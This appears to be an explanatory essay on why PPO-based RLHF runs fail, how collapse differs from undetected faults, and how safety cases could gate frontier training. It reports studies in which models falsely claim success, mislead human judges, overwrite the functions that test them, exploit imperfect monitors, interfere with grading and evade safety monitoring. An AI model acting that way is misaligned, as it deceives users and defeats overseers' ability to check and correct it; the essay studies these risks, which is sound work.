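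OpenAI reports the same learning-rate limit for its policies with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, so size made no obvious difference to that limit. The starting model clearly affects what PPO can achieve, but the idea that large models are inherently more stable remains a conjecture.

### Details that the papers leave out

Two teams can both report using PPO but run code that differs in important ways. Huang and colleagues found more than 20 implementation details that mattered when they reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work, and some were easy to get wrong.

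Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same policy can give the same token two different probabilities on two passes. PPO's probability ratio then differs from 1 before any weight has changed, and the update responds partly to random noise. The KL estimate becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

Another detail concerns the marker that ends a response. Many programs also use this marker to fill the empty space after short texts, and set the training code to ignore the filler. The code then ignores the real endings too, and the model may never learn to stop. This also causes a scoring problem in RLHF, because this team's reward model gave meaningful scores only at the end marker. The researchers used a separate filler token and gave a fixed reward of −1 to responses that lacked an end marker.

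Even with OpenAI's code, researchers trying to reproduce its results had to make educated guesses about parts of the original procedure. They inferred the penalty for unfinished responses from earlier work, and guessed that OpenAI had reused its 117,000 training prompts several times to reach a million responses.

With these details in place, a single learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ worked for supervised training, the reward model and PPO at all three model sizes. No optimisation breakdown was reported in any of the 12 PPO runs, although that is compatible with a true breakdown rate of up to 26 per cent. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time.

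The reproduction is good evidence that a careful open team can get PPO to run reliably, but weaker evidence that missing details caused other teams' failures. Reward whitening, which divides the rewards by their standard deviation, was the only PPO detail that Huang and colleagues switched on and off in their main experiments. It made summaries shorter and less often preferred, though the difference in preference largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length. Mukobi and colleagues had found that whitening helped, so a detail that helps in one project apparently may not help in another.

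### Memory, batches and reward models

PPO needs four models at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. At two bytes per parameter, four models of 7 billion parameters take up 56 of the 80 gigabytes on a large GPU of the time. The gradients and optimiser state for the policy and the critic don't fit in the remaining 24 gigabytes.

Some training programs have saved memory in ways that change the method. According to Hu and colleagues, TRL merged the policy and the critic into one network, or trained only small added matrices. Either change can make the resulting model worse. OpenAI and Huang and colleagues both started the critic from the reward model's weights, which isn't possible with a merged critic. The baseline in *SuperHF* used a modified version of TRL, so these changes may have contributed to the baseline's difficulties, but no experiment tests that.

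Limited memory also restricts how many responses a GPU can generate at once. A team can still use a large batch for each update by processing it in pieces and adding up the gradients. This takes longer, so a team short of time may settle for smaller batches.

Some evidence suggests that small batches are riskier. In the 74 mathematics runs, none of the single-update runs with 1,024 responses per batch failed by the entropy test, and OpenRLHF's smooth run used the same batch size. But Lin and colleagues' runs were unstable with 2,048 responses as well as with 128. OpenAI tested batches of 64 to 1,024 on its 1.3-billion-parameter model and chose 512 because people preferred the results, not because the other runs had collapsed.

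The quality of the reward model also matters. In the summarisation reproduction, both over-optimised policies had 1-billion-parameter reward models, which were right on 63 per cent of new human comparisons, compared with 69 per cent for the largest ones. On one batch of comparisons, the small ones were right 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. A company that can pay for more comparisons and larger reward models should have fewer over-optimised policies, but a count of exploding losses alone would not show that improvement.

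### What each side gains from its account

Reporting incentives may also contribute to the disagreement. Companies gain little from describing their abandoned runs, whereas researchers who propose an alternative to PPO need to show that PPO has a problem. These researchers may also spend more time on their own method than on the PPO baseline.

Interconnects partly supports the general suspicion. The post calls the early papers from OpenAI and Anthropic "unreproducible". It also complains that many papers on new training methods reported absurdly high scores for models that hardly anyone went on to use, including results in which a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4. It adds that some companies also released models with similarly inflated scores. But the post is about exaggerated successes, and it presents no evidence that researchers deliberately made PPO look unstable.

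*SuperHF* only partly fits the suspicion. The researchers had a rival method to promote, and the 37 per cent figure appears early in the paper, well before the result with 20 seeds. But they spent months improving the PPO baseline and published the later result even though it weakened their case, so lazy work on the baseline can't explain their findings.

Selective reporting by companies is easier to document. OpenAI said it picked the InstructGPT checkpoints that people rated highest. That is a sensible way to choose a product, but it means the published models can't represent all the runs. Outsiders don't have the logs, so they can only guess how much the omitted runs would change conclusions about PPO's stability.

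### The dispute after the critic

One popular explanation for PPO's reputation for instability is that the critic causes most of it. Lin and colleagues had seen the critic's error rise sharply before or during their collapses, which made it a plausible cause. By 2025 and 2026, many teams had moved to GRPO and other algorithms without a critic, which provided a rough test of this explanation. If the critic were the main cause, removing it should have removed most of the instability.

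A training run can collapse without a critic. GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ don't use one, and all three collapsed in tests by Liu and colleagues. Plain REINFORCE doesn't use one either, and it collapsed because of training-inference mismatch. A bad critic can still damage a PPO run.

Most of these later runs used rewards that a program could check, so they can't show how often GRPO would collapse with rewards based on human preferences.

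The disagreement is harder to blame on PPO alone because companies and universities both reported collapses in this period, often in the same papers, and both found that the same algorithm worked or failed depending on the learning rate, the age of the data and the surrounding software. In the 74 mathematics runs, which kept the critic, PPO was still stable at some settings.

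## Which definition of failure matters for safety?

For safety, the failures that matter most may be the ones nobody recognises before release. The dispute over PPO is mostly about collapses, and a collapsed model rarely reaches anyone outside the team that trained it, because engineers throw away a model that writes gibberish. The 2019 bug with the flipped signs ruined one OpenAI training run, but OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to ChatGPT's users after it looked good in tests.

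### What the collapse rate leaves out

Suppose a team does 100 RLHF runs and discards the 40 that visibly collapse. If 5 of the remaining 60 models have an undetected fault, such as a tendency to agree with false claims, and the other 55 are sound, then 8.3 per cent of the models the team keeps are faulty.

If a share c of all runs collapses and a share u has an undetected fault, the faulty share of the models that remain is

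u / (1 − c)

The collapse rate alone doesn't determine what share of the surviving models are faulty. If 40 of 100 runs collapse, anywhere from none to all of the remaining 60 models could be faulty. More stable training can even raise that share, if the runs it saves from collapse produce faulty models more often than the runs that would have survived anyway.

| Change | Models kept | With an undetected fault | Share |
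|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 5 | 8.3% |
| Half the collapses prevented, all 20 rescued runs sound | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
| Half the collapses prevented, 5 of the 20 rescued runs faulty | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| A new test catches 4 of the 5 faults | 56 | 1 | 1.8% |

The third row is quite plausible. If some runs collapse because the policy exploits the reward until its text becomes incoherent, a stronger KL penalty might keep the text readable but leave a milder version of the same exploit.

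Collapses still waste compute. In this example, the team discards eight collapsed runs for every faulty model it keeps. Collapses are therefore the bigger loss only if releasing a faulty model does less damage than wasting eight runs, which seems unlikely for a widely used product.

### Equal accuracy, unequal admissions of failure

The most direct evidence that undetected faults are not rare comes from Feng and colleagues, although their runs used GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and so were not RLHF in the strict sense. The model had to combine four numbers to reach a target. Supervised examples had already taught it to admit when an attempt failed, but the next stage rewarded only success at the task. The researchers measured failure disclosure, the share of completed wrong attempts in which the model acknowledged the failure.

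In one experiment, researchers kept the seed, data and batch size fixed and changed only how the program divided each batch into smaller pieces, which affects only rounding. Across six settings, the solve rate stayed between 0.327 and 0.463, while disclosure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. Five repeats with unchanged settings reproduced the original results exactly, so ordinary randomness can't explain the spread.

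For a user, that range can mean more than five times as many wrong answers without an admission, even at the same accuracy. If two models each solve 400 of 1,000 puzzles, the one with a disclosure rate of 0.848 gives about 91 wrong answers without an admission, while the one with a rate of 0.186 gives about 488.

Disclosure can also change late in a run. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, varying only the randomness in later sampling. By step 300, disclosure ranged from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the standard deviation in the typical test was 0.10. Still, a team could find halfway through training that a model usually admits its failures, and end up with one that seldom does.

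A control experiment suggests why. The researchers trained the model on examples that sometimes included the phrase "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to determine when. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency varied from 0 to 90 per cent between runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at step 300. So behaviour that training leaves unspecified can drift, including whether the model admits failure.

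Some of the unadmitted failures were not mentioned at all, but others were falsely reported as successes. In 19 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, these false reports made up between 2 and 59 per cent of completed failures.

The effect isn't universal. Eight PPO runs showed a smaller spread, and smaller-scale tests with Gemma and Phi models showed no large one. Feng and colleagues also used puzzles with exact answers and fixed sets of prompts, so their results don't show how common the problem is in released products. The study does establish that repeated runs of the same recipe can reach fairly similar accuracy while a safety-relevant behaviour varies almost at random, a problem that measuring disclosure would reveal.

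### Wrong answers that convince people

People usually rely on human evaluation to catch faults that automatic scores miss, but RLHF might make human evaluation less reliable too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained the model with PPO against one of two reward models, one built for this task and one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

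In the second task, a model of similar size wrote programs. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers only approximated RLHF. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate what a hurried reviewer would check.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges' approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher after training, although correctness had barely improved. The table shows how often the judges accepted a wrong output, counting only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

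| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges who checked programs put slightly more effort into the trained model's work, spending longer on it and writing more tests. But that model's programs were harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test a judge had written. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the inventions were more convincing after training.

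If this result holds generally, it undermines the definition of a usable policy as one that people prefer on held-out prompts, because a policy could pass that test by becoming better at misleading the judges. Wen and colleagues add that developers who read a few examples may also be misled and miss the fault.

There are good reasons to doubt how general this finding is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to at most 482 tokens before passing it to the policy, although the full passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that they lacked enough information to answer the questions in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could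 not check it against the text.

They then reran the reading task with the general reward model, gave both models the full text, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed around 50 in the original set-up. To separate the causes, they kept the newer model but cut the stories again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn. The older model or the lack of written reasoning must also have contributed to the decline in accuracy they saw when they reran the original set-up.

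This replication covers one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. Chandna and colleagues found related truncation in the programming task but did not retrain that model. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story, so the limited reward model was a deliberate choice. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the truncation.

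Together, the two papers support only the conclusion that RLHF can produce errors that real people find convincing when the reward can't distinguish true answers from plausible ones. How often this happens in a well-built pipeline is unknown. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive to mislead exists, and they think it has already affected products trained on users' feedback.

If the truncation was a mistake, it is also a useful example of a failure that went undetected. The reward rose during training, the paper passed peer review, and the original researchers didn't know that their starting model chose answer B 88.5 per cent of the time.

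### Is reward hacking harmless?

On one view, most reward hacking is not a safety problem, because it comes from a reward model that mispredicts labellers' judgments, not from labellers who reward the wrong thing or a policy that comes to pursue a goal of its own. Mispredictions, the argument goes, only make the product worse. They also show up early, because even a weak model can exploit them, and a company that wants to sell its model has a strong incentive to fix them. Someone worried about AI takeover can therefore concentrate on other problems.

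Wen and colleagues partly agree, writing that exploiting the trained reward is less harmful than misleading people, because people can reject outputs they recognise as bad. The summaries that ended in "pls halp" were recognisably bad, so nobody would have released that policy by accident.

There is also evidence that hacking appears early. *Steering RL Training*, an open-source project on reward hacking, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let a solution overwrite the function meant to test it. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09 per cent of responses. In every unprotected run, the model learned to do it within about 80 to 100 steps, and the finished models exploited the loophole about 79 per cent of the time.

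Reward hacking was harder to fix than the argument implies. Penalizing every hack eliminated the problem when the monitor was always right. When the monitor was right 90 per cent of the time, one of three runs still became a hacking run, and the average hacking rate was 15 per cent. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. A company that trains against an imperfect monitor could therefore replace visible hacks with ones the monitor doesn't detect.

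A more worrying possibility is that a habit of hacking spreads to situations outside training. *Steering RL Training* cites Anthropic experiments from 2025 on reward hacking that generalised into wider misbehaviour in a large model, and on ways to prevent this. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model the size of the company's Opus line on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable, to see what might happen if a company neglected the problem.

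The model learned to hack its rewards, and in simulations it also attacked computer systems without permission, interfered with its own grading and tried to evade safety monitoring. The checkpoint from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. But when there was no clear grader to satisfy, the trained model seemed well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or sabotage research. They report that ordinary behavioural evaluations hardly reveal the problem. They tentatively consider it plausible that reward hacking contributed to recent security incidents, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

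This experiment is strong evidence against treating reward hacking in general as harmless, but it doesn't settle the question for RLHF. The researchers chose the environments for their flaws, and the result concerns large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks. Learning to exploit a reward model trained on human preferences may not generalise in the same way. Nobody has shown that it does, but the experiment is a reason to test for it.

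The commercial part of the argument is also weak, because companies have an incentive to fix the faults that customers dislike, and early users of the GPT-4o update seemed to like it. Fixing the crude exploits may leave the subtle ones in place. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways. If so, researchers can learn little about larger models from the faults that are easy to catch in small ones.

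It seems best to judge a hack by whether people would notice it and by its consequences. Where the error came from matters less, partly because a reward model is trained on people's judgments and tends to have the same blind spots.

### Why collapses still matter

Visible instability can affect safety through the way teams respond to it. They restart runs, go back to checkpoints from before a collapse, and keep the best seed. Each of these choices relies on a score, so a fault that raises the score is more likely to remain in the final model.

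To see how large the effect can be, suppose the team releases the highest-scoring of the 60 remaining models from the earlier example, and the scores of the sound models follow a bell curve.

| Effect of the fault on a model's score | Chance that the top-scoring model is faulty |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Adds one standard deviation | About 43% |
| Adds two standard deviations | About 86% |

A fault that makes answers more persuasive would plausibly raise a score based on human approval, even on new prompts. So the team needs a test whose score the fault doesn't raise, such as checking the answers against a source.

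Instability also makes safety results hard to reproduce. A team whose runs collapse 40 per cent of the time has to start about 33 to get 20 finished runs, the number in Feng and colleagues' main set. Each full-text run by Chandna and colleagues used eight GPUs for about three days, and they could manage only one at a time. At that pace, 33 runs would take more than three months. Chandna and colleagues left out a comparison that would have separated the effect of the newer model from that of written reasoning, partly because they lacked computing time.

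Researchers who do only one run can easily mistake luck for a property of the recipe. One group might find that its model reports most of its failures and publish the recipe as safe. A second group could follow the same steps on different GPUs and get a model that rarely reports them.

It is less clear whether collapses warn of hidden faults. Tiny numerical differences can cause both. The mismatch between generating and training programs caused collapses, and the rounding changed disclosure. A fragile recipe is therefore a reason to test more behaviours. But steady training curves don't make those tests less necessary, because disclosure swung widely in the experiments by Feng and colleagues while the solve rate held fairly steady. Measuring the connection would require counting collapses and hidden faults across many recipes, which no study seems to have done.

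The case for ignoring visible failures also depends on a bad model doing no harm until someone releases it. This is a reasonable assumption for a model that only writes text for a reward model to score, but an agent with access to tools can do damage during training or testing, before the team discards the run.

### What OpenAI would require before a run continues

Other industries ask for a safety case when a system could do harm before anyone sees a fault. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

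OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training itself. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

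The documentation would cover the training signal, the containment of the model and the monitoring of what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures:

- AI agents and people review the training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
- The team tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets thresholds for blocking.
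- Automated graders don't see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide what a monitor might look for there.
- The team uses checkpoints from the run to search for weaknesses in the isolated environments, and stores records of the agents' actions so that nobody can alter them.
- A live monitor alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

The approval procedure is just as important. According to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone who did not write the case looks for flaws in its argument and prepares a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if a new problem, such as a security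 flaw, might invalidate it.

A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the team to give reasons for continuing a run, whereas an engineer watching training curves lets it continue unless something looks wrong. If the team has no test for some dangerous behaviour, that counts against the run. A safety case is therefore much better suited to undetected faults than any threshold for reward or KL.

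Bu reports that the monitoring should reliably detect known kinds of misbehaviour, so detecting unknown kinds depends on the dissenting report and on chance. OpenAI also plans for faults that are discovered late. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to trace every further use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. Otherwise, an undetected fault could pass into later models whose own training looked healthy.

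In August 2026, for reasons unrelated to reward curves, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff were also expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The extra monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

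The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It presented the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the same approach.

### A different definition for each decision

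People who disagree about whether a run failed often have different decisions to make. The table matches each decision with the definition of failure that suits it best.

| Decision | What should count as a failure | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to stop a run | Signs of breakdown, or a safety alert that nobody can explain | The current state of the run |
| Which recipe to use | No usable policy, or safety-relevant behaviour that varies widely | Several complete runs |
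| Whether to release a model | Any fault beyond the limits for its intended use | The exact checkpoint on offer |
| Whether RLHF is a good method | Faults that remain when a competent team uses it, compared with the alternatives | Many projects, including what happened after release |

An oversensitive test for stopping a run is acceptable, because the team can resume from the saved state after a false alarm and lose only some time. Waiting for proof that a collapse is permanent wastes compute, and waiting for proof that an agent has misbehaved could be much worse.

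A recipe needs a stricter standard because the team will use it again. Suppose recipe A collapses in 40 of 100 runs, and one of the 60 remaining models has a hidden fault. Recipe B never collapses, but ten of its 100 models have hidden faults. Recipe A wastes far more compute, but only 1.7 per cent of its remaining models are faulty, compared with 10 per cent for B, so an engineer who chose the recipe with fewer collapses would choose the more dangerous one.

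Feng and colleagues faced this kind of choice when they tested a change to their recipe. They penalised drift from the reference policy, but only on wrong answers in the correct format. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of disclosure between runs fell from 0.189 to 0.089, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In the 7-billion-parameter model, false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 per cent of completed failures, and the solve rate rose slightly. A team that compared only solve rates would reject the change for the smaller model without learning that it made disclosure more consistent between runs.

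Tests of the actual model matter more to a release decision than the recipe's track record, because a single run can turn out safer or less safe than the recipe's usual result. Test results from a closely related model aren't a substitute. If a team fixes a small bug and trains again, or moves the same job to a different type of GPU, it has a new model and needs to repeat the safety tests.

Judging RLHF as a method requires the most care in identifying causes. Feng and colleagues found unstable disclosure in training without any human feedback, so finding the same fault in a chatbot wouldn't show that RLHF had caused it. A fair comparison would also have to look for undetected faults in models that had only supervised training. Some failures also come from the training set-up. When Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the whole story, and used the newer model and written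 reasoning, PPO against a reward model of human preferences made the answers more accurate.
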